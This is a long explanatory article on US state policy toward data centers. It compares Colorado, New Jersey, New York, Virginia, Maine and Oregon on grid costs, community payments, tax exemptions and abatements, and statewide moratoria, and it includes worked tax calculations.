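The bill would also have let operators run backup engines and turbines only in emergencies and for up to 50 hours a year of testing and maintenance. Diesel generators would have had to meet the strictest federal emissions standards for their type. The bill left water use to the local government, which would have decided what counted as efficient technology. A statewide limit would have been hard to set, because a gallon used in a dry area can do more harm than one used near a large river.

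Stronger rules applied in what Colorado calls disproportionately impacted communities, broadly places where low-income residents or people of color already face heavy environmental burdens. Before applying for a permit, a developer had to hold at least three public hearings or comment periods, including one on a weekend, one after 5 p.m. and one before noon. The developer also had to pay for an independent study of how the data center would add to existing pollution, with the state choosing who carried it out.

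In these communities, the bill also required a community benefits agreement before construction could begin. Such a requirement gives residents much more leverage than New York's advice does, but it can also give them a veto, like the one Massachusetts towns had over cannabis shops. A state that makes agreements mandatory for data centers needs a way to resolve deadlocks, such as the one Michigan gave wind and solar developers.

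Colorado's proposal had the most detailed reporting rules of these proposals. From 2028, it would have required each operator to give the state its electricity use for every hour of the year, the running time of each backup generator, its total and peak daily water use, and the source of that water. The state would have published an annual report, giving water utilities the site-level figures they told the Federation of American Scientists they lacked. Operators would also have had to disclose subsidies from local governments.

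On September 14, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed state regulators to penalize data centers that don't disclose details of their water use, according to Ward.

After Colorado's legislature shelved both the bill and a rival one offering tax breaks, the Federation of American Scientists called for a new attempt. In its August memo, *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, the group recommended starting with reports on electricity and water use. It blamed the lack of monitoring for the public's near-complete loss of trust in data centers.

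In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Standardize Data Center Development to Benefit Colorado Communities* (2026) argued for a single law that promotes economic development and protects the environment. Elizabeth Hartman, who wrote the proposal, wants the state to require data centers to be "clean, flexible, efficient, and beneficial". A flexible data center can draw less power from the grid when demand is high. Hartman argues that local moratoria, such as Denver's, are temporary and may cause Colorado to miss out on the benefits of the data center boom. She thinks rural places that are losing coal plants have the most to gain, because they need new jobs and property tax revenue.

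Hartman is right that a local pause doesn't decide who pays for the grid. She also notes that projects waiting to connect to the US grid could supply more than twice as much power as the grid has now, and that building for speculative demand can raise other customers' bills. Requiring a long contract or an up-front payment would help limit speculative demand, because a developer without a serious plan is less likely to commit the money. But combining development incentives with environmental rules in one bill may not make the bill easier to pass.

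### Comparing the terms

| Term | New York's framework | New Jersey | Colorado's failed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice | Law on power costs and wages, conditions on some state aid, advice on the rest | Law |
| Size threshold | 50 MW in the governor's order | 5 MW for wages; "large" data centers for power costs | Above 30 MW, or above 60 MW for several on one site |
| Setbacks and noise | Towns negotiate over noise | Advice to set noise limits at the property line | Local rules, but no approval by right |
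| Water | Towns negotiate | Advice to require efficient cooling | Efficient technology, as the local government defines it |
| Grid upgrades | Left to state regulators | Data centers pay, under rules still to come in August 2026 | Data centers pay up front or through a contract of at least 15 years |
| Community payment | At least $1 million per MW | No recommended amount | Mandatory agreement in some communities |
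| Disclosure | Annual public report | Advice to require annual reports | Annual report to the state, including hourly electricity use |
| Enforcement | The town's contract | Utility regulator for power; loss of tax credits for some projects; otherwise the town's contract | No grid connection without payment or a contract |

New Jersey and Colorado were strictest about power costs, which towns have the least control over. They left noise and distance from homes mostly to local officials. Michigan, by contrast, set statewide limits on both for solar farms. Local limits make sense for data centers because more noise is tolerable beside an airport than beside a quiet neighborhood. But they also preserve many of the differences between counties that developers complain about now.

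A state could reduce those differences and still let each town set its own noise limit. It could require every town to measure noise at the same place and with the same weighting for low-frequency sound. An engineer could then compare one county's 65-decibel limit with another's 55-decibel limit.

### Terms that companies offer themselves

Some companies have begun to make the same promises to every town. In January 2026, Microsoft pledged to "pay its own way" so that its data centers wouldn't raise residents' electricity costs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers* (2026), reports that Microsoft also promised to create jobs and use less water. One way it saves water is by reusing the same liquid to cool its chips instead of constantly taking in new water.

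A company's pledge, such as Microsoft's promise on electricity, can take effect much faster than a law and may help in states that have no rules. It can also cover power costs, which a town couldn't have negotiated. But the company can change its policy, and residents who have no contract with it would probably have trouble enforcing the original pledge. Microsoft's promise becomes much more useful if a regulator writes it into the company's electricity rates or a utility includes it in a long-term contract.

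Meta has made a more specific offer in Indiana, where it is building a $10 billion data center. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the company will give $1 million a year for 20 years to a fund that helps families in the county with their energy bills. That $20 million is 0.2% of the investment. New York's figure came to 4.5% for the Genesee County project, more than 20 times as large a share. The comparison isn't exact, because Meta may make other payments in Indiana and New York's figure is only a recommendation. Still, a state's opening request may be much larger than what a company offers on its own.

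The large technology companies didn't say publicly whether they would accept New York's terms. Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters when the framework came out, and Amazon, Google and Meta didn't immediately respond.

Company pledges also don't cover some developers. Many data centers belong to firms, such as QTS, that build them and lease the space to others. A pledge by Microsoft doesn't bind its landlord unless Microsoft makes it a condition of the lease. New Jersey's law on power costs applies to large data centers whether or not their owners have made pledges.

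## How would a statewide standard change data center taxes?

New York recommends that a developer pay its host town $1 million per MW, but tax breaks can offset much of that payment. A state could standardize the two main breaks, which are state sales tax exemptions on equipment and local property tax abatements.

### Sales tax exemptions

A company that buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax would ordinarily owe $60 million. An exemption saves it that amount on the first purchase and each time it replaces the servers, typically every five years. Over 20 years the company would buy four sets, so the exemption would be worth $240 million if prices stayed the same.

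Virginia gets much less economic activity from data centers' later equipment purchases than from their construction. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state legislature, found that construction makes up about 20% of data centers' capital spending, and that most of this money probably stays in Virginia. Computers and mechanical equipment make up 68%, and most of that money goes to companies in other states. Virginia's tax exemption still covers replacement equipment. Washington State stopped exempting replacement servers on July 1, 2026, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026), but it didn't repeal its whole exemption.

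In April 2026, 14 of the 38 states with tax incentives for data centers didn't disclose how much revenue they lost, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Good Jobs First counted at least 36 states with sales tax exemptions for the industry, as quoted in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*.

States that publish figures have often badly underestimated the cost of their data center tax exemptions. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal year 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, which implies an earlier estimate of about $330 million. It expects to lose nearly $3 billion the next year, according to a Good Jobs First study that AutoInformed summarized. Texas expected to lose $130 million and lost more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025, Bloomberg Tax reported. Ohio projected a loss of $136 million and lost $1.6 billion, according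 to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026).

Virginia first estimated that its sales tax exemption for data centers would cost about $1.5 million a year, according to Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*. In fiscal 2025, data center operators reported saving $1.94 billion in state and local sales tax on $33.2 billion of purchases, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

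The cost of data center tax exemptions can grow quickly because most exemptions have no yearly budget. Any company that qualifies can use the exemption for as much equipment as it buys. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of Illinois projects with an exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024.

### Is the community fund worth the abatement?

Towns and counties tax land and buildings, and in many states they also tax business equipment. JLARC found that data centers provided 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which cut its real estate tax rate as a result. In Joliet, Illinois, officials expect a proposed data center to pay about $310 million in property tax over 30 years, according to Third Way.

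The tax revenue from a data center depends heavily on local rates. For a data center with $150 million of equipment, JLARC calculated that some Virginia counties would collect $10.8 million in equipment tax over five years and others only $0.4 million.

Towns often grant an abatement in exchange for a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), a negotiated yearly sum. Marysville, Ohio, exempts each new building from property tax for 15 years and expects a PILOT of about $1.2 million a year, plus adjustments. Warrenton, Missouri, takes legal title to the equipment and leases it back to the developer, which makes the equipment exempt. The developer then pays most local bodies 25% of the tax it would have owed, and pays the fire and ambulance districts 100%.

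According to the Federation of American Scientists, a developer should pay at least as much into a community fund as it saves through a tax abatement. If the abatement saves the developer $90 a year for ten years, the developer should pay at least $900. Otherwise the town would have done better to collect the tax.

The test needs to account for when the developer pays. At the 5% discount rate from the earlier examples, ten yearly payments of $90 are worth $695 at the start, so a developer that pays immediately owes only $695. If the town instead receives the full $900 at the end of the tenth year, that payment is worth only $553 at the start.

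Equipment also loses value. Suppose a data center has a $400 million building and $1 billion of servers, and the town taxes both at 1% a year. The building keeps its value, but the servers lose $200 million in taxable value each year until the company replaces them after five years.

| Year | Building tax | Server tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| 2 | $4 million | $8 million | $12 million |
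| 3 | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 5 | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| **Five years** | **$20 million** | **$30 million** | **$50 million** |

If the new servers cost the same as the old ones, the tax savings over the next five years are the same too. A full ten-year abatement saves the developer $100 million, which is worth $78.7 million at the start. To offset the abatement, the developer would have to pay the town $78.7 million immediately or about $10.2 million a year for ten years.

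A town can easily undervalue or overvalue this $100 million abatement. Officials will get $70 million if they forget that the company will replace its servers, and $140 million if they multiply the first year's tax by ten.

Suppose the data center is 100 MW and the developer offers the full $100 million that New York recommends, in 20 equal yearly payments. Those payments have a present value of $62.3 million. The town would be $16.4 million worse off than if it had refused the abatement and asked for no payment.

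Festus, Missouri, shows why it matters how long a developer's payments and tax breaks last. The developer's community payments stop after ten years, but its equipment tax abatement lasts 25. The city forgives all of the tax for the first five years, 95% for the next ten and 75% for the last ten.

### Repeal

The simplest statewide standard is to give data centers no tax breaks. Governor Hochul has promised to pass a law in New York's next legislative session that ends all sales tax abatements for them, according to *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026).

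Khalifeh was reporting on a Reinvent Albany study of 11 data centers in Rockland County, north of New York City. The group found that public agencies had offered the data centers' owners at least $321 million in support since 2013. The data centers created the equivalent of 298 full-time jobs, or about $1.08 million in offered support per job.

The total includes commitments that the companies haven't fully claimed. It also includes cheap electricity from the New York Power Authority, a state-owned producer, which says the public doesn't subsidize that power. Bloomberg's share of the electricity support was over $68 million. Even so, among major subsidy deals in New York between 2014 and 2018, data centers received 34 times the average amount per job.

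Hochul's promise covers only sales tax, so a developer could still seek cheap power and a property tax abatement. Reinvent Albany wants the state to limit these too. In New York, industrial development agencies, which are mostly county or city bodies, grant many local tax breaks under their own written policies. The group proposes that those policies set narrow ranges for data center tax breaks, which would limit how far towns can underbid each other. It also proposes subtracting any support through cheap electricity from a company's other subsidies and requiring companies that miss their job targets to return money.

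Virginia came close to repealing its data center tax exemption in 2026. The state Senate proposed ending the exemption, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). The exemption accounted for 53% of the state's spending on economic incentives between fiscal 2015 and 2024, according to JoJack (2025) in *JLARC*. The dispute held up the state budget for months and threatened to cause Virginia's first government shutdown, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*.

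In mid-June, the Senate's finance committee offered to keep the exemption and charge data centers for their diesel generators instead. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports a proposed fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending on the generators' capacity and emissions. A site with 100 MW of generators would have owed $3.5 million to $4.5 million.

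Under the budget Virginia's legislature passed on June 22, data centers keep their sales tax exemption but pay a tax of 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. The tax runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028, and can raise no more than $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*).

A 100 MW data center running constantly would owe about $9.6 million a year. Unlike a sales tax, the charge applies to existing data centers even when they aren't buying equipment. But because of the cap, the state collects nothing extra once the industry uses more than about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly 6,200 MW on average. The $600 million cap is less than a third of what the exemption saved data centers in fiscal 2025.

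Neither side considers the matter settled. Andrews (2026) reported that senators promised to keep trying to repeal the exemption. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, says a joint legislative subcommittee will study data center taxes and make recommendations before the 2027 session.

Other states have paused their tax breaks or closed them to new projects. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate* (2026) reports that Illinois declared a two-year pause from July 1, 2026, Arizona's budget imposed a three-year one, and Ohio's governor told officials to stop handling new requests while the legislature studied the issue. It also describes an Oregon law that now bars new data centers from the standard property tax exemptions in enterprise zones, where the state encourages business investment. If towns are competing on property tax,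 a rule like Oregon's does more to stop them than repealing the sales tax exemption would.

### Conditions and guarantees

A state can also keep its tax break but add conditions. In May 2026, Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania released standards on energy costs, transparency, workers and the environment. Developers must meet them to receive the sales tax exemption, other state support and faster permits. Shapiro warned that without reform the exemption could cost the state $517 million a year by fiscal 2031.

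According to the Federation of American Scientists, Shapiro's executive order requires data centers to provide information on these subjects to qualify for certain tax incentives. The effect of this requirement depends largely on whether officials evaluate the information or only collect it. If they only collect it, a developer could meet the requirement even by disclosing that its project will raise household electricity bills.

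Indiana passed a law in March that requires a data center to reach an agreement with local officials before it can claim state tax incentives. This gives a town leverage even where its zoning allows data centers by right. Kentucky requires an independent study of a project's effects and a plan for eventually dismantling it, according to the World Resources Institute.

Conditions on a tax break work only if meeting them costs a company less than the tax break saves. In the earlier example, the exemption saved a company $60 million on each set of servers. If a clean power rule cost the company $40 million over the same five years, it would comply and still be $20 million ahead. If the rule cost $80 million, the company would give up the exemption and pay the tax, so the state would collect $60 million but not get the clean power.

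Some conditions are easy to meet. Virginia generally requires a company to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs. Industry representatives told JLARC that one 250,000-square-foot data center employs about that many people, and a company can count all its data centers in the same locality toward the total. This condition is unlikely to change anything for a large campus.

Kansas has instead offered certainty. Senate Bill 98, passed in 2025, exempts data centers that cost more than $250 million from state and local sales tax for 20 years. If the equipment is replaced every five years, the exemption covers the original equipment and three replacements.

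Companies value a long-term tax guarantee because, as JLARC found, they usually compare sites by their costs over 15 to 20 years. But a state can't know in advance how much the guarantee will cost. If Virginia had guaranteed its exemption for 20 years based on its first estimate, legislators could have done little when the cost passed $1 billion. JLARC recommended keeping an expiration date so that legislators have to review the exemption periodically.

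Virginia's data center tax exemption generally expires in 2035, but the state has already promised to extend it for companies that meet investment and job targets. A company that invests at least $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs can keep the exemption until 2040, and one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs can keep it until 2050. In 2024, only Amazon's cloud computing business had an extension agreement. JLARC warned that taking the extension away could lead to a legal challenge.

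JLARC also suggested a partial exemption after 2035. A 1% sales tax on data center equipment would have raised about $160 million for the state in fiscal 2023, while leaving companies most of their savings. A state could safely guarantee a reduced rate like this for longer than a full exemption.

### Fixed payments and shared revenue

A state could replace negotiated abatements with one formula for every project. In the example above, the town's tax revenue fell from $14 million in the first year to $6 million in the fifth, then returned to $14 million. A fixed payment of $10.2 million a year would be worth the same over ten years and would make budgeting much easier. For a 100 MW site, that is $102,000 per MW each year.

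A fixed payment per MW would spare the town from arguing with the company over what used servers are worth. But if chips became more expensive, the town would miss out on the extra tax. A state could reduce this problem by updating the rate every few years for new projects.

Starting in 2029, St. Louis will compare the tax revenue from one data center with yearly projections that total $432.3 million over ten years. The developer will pay the city $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall. The city still bears 85% of the loss, so this protects it less than a fixed payment would.

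A formula can also determine who gets the money. In 2025, Memphis passed an ordinance that reserves 25% of the property tax from AI data centers for public projects within five miles of the site. If a data center paid $10 million a year in property tax, the surrounding area would get $2.5 million.

Memphis divides its own city revenue, so its ordinance is only a model for what a state could do. A five-mile circle covers about 79 square miles and could easily include several small towns. A state law could send part of the tax to other towns in the area, much as Pennsylvania does with its gas fee. West Virginia already splits data center revenue by a state formula.

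Sharing tax revenue would give towns less reason to underbid each other, because a town that lost the project would still receive something. But if the host town abates the entire property tax, a 25% share for its neighbors would be worth nothing. A state that wants towns to share revenue would have to limit abatements or calculate the neighbors' share before any abatement.

### Do tax breaks attract data centers?

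Supporters of the sales tax exemption argue that it isn't a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) points out that states almost always exempt the machinery businesses use for production, and that servers are the same kind of equipment. JLARC agreed that the exemption fits this principle. If so, much of the "lost revenue" is money the state wouldn't normally collect from a manufacturer.

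This is a good argument about sales tax, but it doesn't justify exempting data centers from property tax that other local businesses pay. It also has little bearing on whether the exemption brings in new projects, the usual reason states have given for it.

JLARC's 2024 audit offers some evidence that Virginia's tax exemption attracts data centers. About 90% of the state's data center industry, measured by power, uses the exemption. Company representatives all told the auditors that letting it expire would make it harder for Virginia to attract and keep data centers. Some said they would then build only what was "absolutely necessary" in the state. Almost all of Virginia's main rivals also had exemptions. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, cites the audit as confirmation that the exemption works.

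These companies save money if legislators believe them, which makes what they say weaker evidence. JLARC said it was difficult to predict exactly what would happen if the exemption expired. It also noted that Northern Virginia's other advantages, such as its fiber network and nearby customers, might keep data centers there even at a higher tax rate.

Virginia's official estimate of the sales tax exemption's benefits depends heavily on how much investment the exemption attracted. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimated that data centers' investments in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would generate $5.3 billion in state and local taxes through 2029, or $2.1 billion after subtracting $3.2 billion in sales tax savings. It then assumed, based on a 2019 JLARC study, that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. On that assumption, Virginia would have collected only $0.9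 billion without it, so the exemption gained the state and its localities about $1.3 billion.

The answer is very different if the exemption attracted less of the investment. Projects that would have come without the exemption would have paid sales tax on top of all their other taxes. If every project had come anyway, Virginia would have collected $8.6 billion.

| Investment that needed the exemption | Net revenue with it | Revenue without it | Gain or loss |
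|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion gain |
| 75% | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | About even |
| 50% | $2.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $2.2 billion loss |
| 25% | $2.1 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.3 billion loss |

The exemption pays for itself only if it attracted at least three-quarters of the investment. Bartik's highest estimate for other incentives is 25%. The figure for data centers is probably higher because the exemption is unusually valuable. The calculation also uses company-reported data that no state agency checked.

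Local governments also get most of the benefit, $3.6 billion of the $5.3 billion, mainly from property tax, although the state gives up most of the sales tax. The department didn't subtract local incentives because it lacked the data. If Virginia's localities gave back 70% of their share, roughly the rate in Cedar Rapids, total revenue would fall to $2.8 billion, less than the exemption costs. A state that justifies its sales tax exemption by the property tax it brings in should be wary of letting towns abate that tax.

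More recent evidence also suggests that some tax breaks aren't necessary. Power 107's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* reports that Microsoft declined all property tax abatements in St. Joseph County, Indiana, in early 2026 as part of a broader pledge. Moore's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that opponents of exemptions cite signs that companies would build many data centers without the exemptions. Microsoft's choice doesn't show what a smaller developer would do, and neither source measures how many projects would have come without tax breaks.

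Losing a sales tax exemption could raise costs by 7% or more, according to reporting by The Information cited by TechRadar. That is enough to matter when two states have equally good sites, but it matters less if the rival state has also paused its exemption, as Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have. JLARC's 90% figure dates from when competition between states was increasing and may already be too high.

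A town can apply the same reasoning to an abatement. In the earlier example, the town needed $78.7 million to make up for the tax it gave away, assuming the data center would have come anyway. If there was a 25% chance that the developer would have left without the abatement, the town would need about $59 million, ignoring the cost of public services. At a 90% chance, it would need about $8 million.

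## How does a statewide moratorium work?

A state can stop approving data centers while officials write statewide terms. By early December 2026, the governors of New York and Oregon had ordered such pauses. New York's legislature had also passed a broader one, which Governor Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed. Maine's legislature passed a pause in April, but the governor vetoed it.

These four measures differ in which projects they stop. Drafters of a moratorium must choose a minimum project size and decide which permits to halt. States rarely decide zoning for a data center, so they tend to withhold something else the developer needs, such as an air permit for backup generators. Drafters must also decide whether to exempt projects already under way, and whether the pause ends on a fixed date or when officials finish a task such as a study.

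The scope of a statewide moratorium depends partly on who imposes it. A legislature can pause almost any approval, including a town's, while a governor can usually only direct state agencies, within the powers existing laws provide.

The effect of a moratorium depends heavily on the minimum size of data center it covers. The average US data center was about 40 MW in 2025, so a 20 MW threshold covers a typical data center and a 50 MW threshold doesn't. A 20 MW data center running constantly uses as much electricity as about 16,000 homes, and a 50 MW one uses as much as about 41,000.

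### New York's executive order

Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. It halts some state environmental permits for building or expanding any data center that uses, or could use, at least 50 MW. The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the permits, must set aside applications filed after that date, as well as earlier ones it had not yet declared complete. Suppose two developers each applied in May to build a 60 MW data center. If DEC declared the first application complete on July 10 but was still waiting for the second developer's emissions study on July 14, it could keep processing the first application but would have to set aside the second.

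Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that buildings on the same site or adjoining sites count as one data center, so a developer can't avoid the order by splitting a 60 MW project into two adjacent 30 MW buildings. Installing gas turbines wouldn't avoid it either, because the pause depends on how much power the site can use from any source. Turbines could, however, reduce the community payment that New York recommends, which depends on power from the utility. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

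The moratorium pauses only discretionary permits. A developer can still get approvals that DEC must grant to anyone who meets set criteria, such as a registration or coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. Some large projects might need nothing more from DEC. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that the order may not affect a project that needs only local approvals.

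Towns can still issue their own permits, but this won't help most large projects. A 635 MW data center proposed near Massena, in northern New York, would have 316 diesel generators, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Even if the local planning board approves the project, the developer would almost certainly still need a state air permit for that many generators, and would have to wait for it.

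The order has no deadline, though news reports have often described it as a one-year pause. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), for example, gives its length as "up to a year". One year is Hochul's estimate of how long the required study will take, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

That study is a generic environmental impact statement, which examines a whole type of project instead of a single site. The state's Department of Public Service must cover data centers' effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. It must take public comments and hold a hearing before issuing the final statement and its findings, which end the pause. Other work under the order does have deadlines, but meeting them doesn't lift the pause. The department must hold a technical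 conference on grid connections by December 31, 2026, and publish a white paper on them by February 12, 2027. DEC has 12 months to report on whether its rules for water withdrawals need to change.

If the pause lasts until the study is finished, the state will have the evidence before it approves more large projects. But a slow agency can extend the pause without anyone voting for it, and developers can't plan around an unknown date. Davis Polk tells clients to treat their applications as on hold indefinitely. The pause could also end before the state has finished its rules, such as how to divide the cost of grid upgrades.

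Davis Polk also suggests that developers consider shrinking their projects below 50 MW. That could work for a 55 MW data center, but most of the large proposals in New York are far above that limit. The Rockefeller Institute describes five, which range from 180 MW to 635 MW. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), 28 large data centers waiting for grid connections would add 9,682 MW, an average of about 346 MW each.

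### The act on its way to Hochul's desk

New York's legislature had passed its own moratorium on June 4, almost six weeks before the order. Hochul's staff told Axios that she chose an executive order to move as quickly as possible while she kept negotiating with legislators (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026).

The New York State Senate bill *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 20 MW of peak demand. For one year, DEC couldn't issue any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a data center of that size. A developer couldn't avoid the moratorium by applying only for a registration, as it might under the executive order. The bill exempts data centers that have started construction by the day it takes effect, and it lets DEC renew or modify existing permits. Like the order, it doesn't affect local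 permits.

An earlier New York bill was much stricter. JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* describes that version, under which the pause would have lasted until the state issued its final regulations, which it could not have done for at least three years.

The shorter pause creates a timing problem. DEC must publish a report on data centers' environmental effects within 18 months, but the pause lasts only 12. If Hochul signed the act on December 15, 2026, DEC could start issuing permits again on December 15, 2027, and the final report might not appear until June 2028. (The Rockefeller Institute's summary gives 18 months as the earliest date for the report, but in the bill it is the latest.)

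Most of the act is permanent. A company would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC could issue a permit for a data center of 20 MW or more. It would have to give residents 30 days' notice and tell them how much power and water the site would use and which tax breaks the company had received or applied for. These requirements would make secrecy agreements much less useful to developers, at least in the last few months before approval.

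The act would also put large data centers in their own class of electricity, gas and water customers, so that other customers wouldn't pay for equipment built to serve the data centers. It goes further than New Jersey's law or Colorado's failed bill by charging data centers for the increases they cause in market prices. Suppose the wholesale price of electricity rises by $5 per megawatt-hour and regulators attribute $3 of that to large data centers. If other customers buy 10 million megawatt-hours a year, the data centers would have to cover $30 million. The $3 would be hard to work out, because fuel costs and cold winters also move the price. Utilities would have until June 1, 2030, to put the new rates fully into effect. If the pause began in December 2026, that deadline would fall about two and a half years after it ended. Utilities would have some reason to act sooner, since regulators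 couldn't approve any other rate increase for a utility that hadn't proposed the new class.

The act would require data centers of 5 MW or more to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, two-thirds starting in 2035 and 90% starting in 2040. A 30 MW data center running constantly uses 262,800 megawatt-hours a year, so it would need 87,600 megawatt-hours of renewable electricity in 2030 and about 236,500 in 2040.

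New data centers of 20 MW or more would also have to fund heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents of the host community, along with local infrastructure such as broadband and drinking water systems. New York's voluntary framework leaves this spending to negotiation. Other permanent rules cover construction wages, apprenticeships and the use of American steel.

Business groups opposed the whole bill, but some unions objected only to the pause. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, had no objection to the rest of the bill but said his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers and wanted the jobs, according to News From The States.

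Hochul signed the executive order, not the act, although Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported in July that she had signed the act. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2 that the act had not yet reached her. Once the legislature delivers it, she has ten days to sign it, veto it or sign it on the condition that legislators agree to changes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, said during the debate that she expected changes. Since the order already pauses the largest projects, one possible compromise is to drop the act's pause and keep its permanent rules.

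A veto may be more likely, as Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted soon after the order. The bill passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Those totals are just above the two-thirds needed to override a veto (42 senators and 100 Assembly members). But the legislature has adjourned for the year, so an override would require members to return to Albany and almost all of the bill's supporters to vote for it again.

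### Maine's veto and the mill in Jay

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped data centers above 20 MW until November 2027 and created a council to help towns assess proposals. Maine isn't a major destination for data centers, but a couple of proposals had met intense local opposition, according to WBUR's *The data center boom meets resistance in Maine* (2026). The sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, said data centers could have a place in the state, but that nobody had shown the tradeoffs to be worthwhile for electricity customers, water supplies or local economies.

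Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition argued that the bill would also worry companies in other industries, because it would show that Maine was willing to ban a business that had become politically unpopular. This objection is weaker against a pause with a fixed end than against a permanent ban, but a company choosing where to spend billions of dollars might still take the pause into account.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026. She supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted a data center planned for the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay. Tom's Hardware quotes her as saying that the project "enjoys strong local support from its host community and region".

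Jay had lost a fifth of its tax base when the paper mill closed. A town that loses that much has to raise its tax rate by 25% to collect the same revenue, so a household that paid $2,000 a year would owe $2,500. It can also cut services or look for a new taxpayer. Jay had found one in the $550 million data center, which would reuse the mill site. Under LD 307, the project could have gone ahead only if the developer was willing to wait until November 2027.

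Legislators could have protected Jay without naming it. New York's act exempts projects that have started construction. The Rockefeller Institute refers to development "already occurring" at the mill, so a similar rule might have been enough, depending on how far the work had gone. The legislature could also have exempted former industrial sites, though that would have exempted other developers reusing old factories too.

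A broader option is to exempt any project that its host town approves. This would respect the choices of towns like Jay, but it would miss one of the main reasons to act statewide, which is that a town can welcome a data center whose grid costs fall mostly on people elsewhere.

### Oregon's pause on pollution permits

Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon began with a much smaller measure on September 8, 2026, when she told state agencies to stop work on requests to lease, buy or cross state land for data centers. The pause lasts through July 1, 2027, unless she or the legislature replaces it, according to *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land* from the Oregon Governor's Office. Her office said no agency was considering such a project, so the pause had little immediate effect.

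Kotek announced the land pause at a rally outside the Capitol. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) quotes her telling the crowd, "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law." A month later, on October 9, she went much further and told the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to stop issuing air and water pollution permits until July 2027 to any company that wants to build or enlarge a data center.

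Kotek had repeatedly insisted that she couldn't impose a statewide moratorium without the legislature, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). But her letter asking DEQ to pause permits came close to imposing one. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) explains that most hyperscale data centers can't go ahead without an air or water permit. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a "de facto" moratorium. The city and county of Umatilla, where Amazon has many of its data centers, have asked a court to overturn it.

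The pause also covers cities and counties that want to renew or change their own wastewater permits to accommodate a data center. Otherwise a developer could avoid applying for a water permit by sending its wastewater to a city treatment plant. News accounts of the letter mention no minimum size, so the pause probably applies to any data center that needs one of these permits.

A DEQ spokesperson said the agency is still drafting permits and stops only when they are ready for public comment, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). This could make the delay much shorter than the pause itself, which lasts almost nine months. If a developer applied on October 9 and DEQ needed six months to draft the permit, the draft would be ready in early April and the project would lose less than three months. New York's order doesn't shorten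 the delay this way, because DEC has to set applications aside.

Kotek wants the time so that her seven-member Data Center Advisory Committee can make recommendations and the legislature can meet in January 2027. The committee was supposed to deliver a cost-benefit analysis by mid-September but instead produced 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions." Its recommendations are now due by the end of the year, according to Baumhardt.

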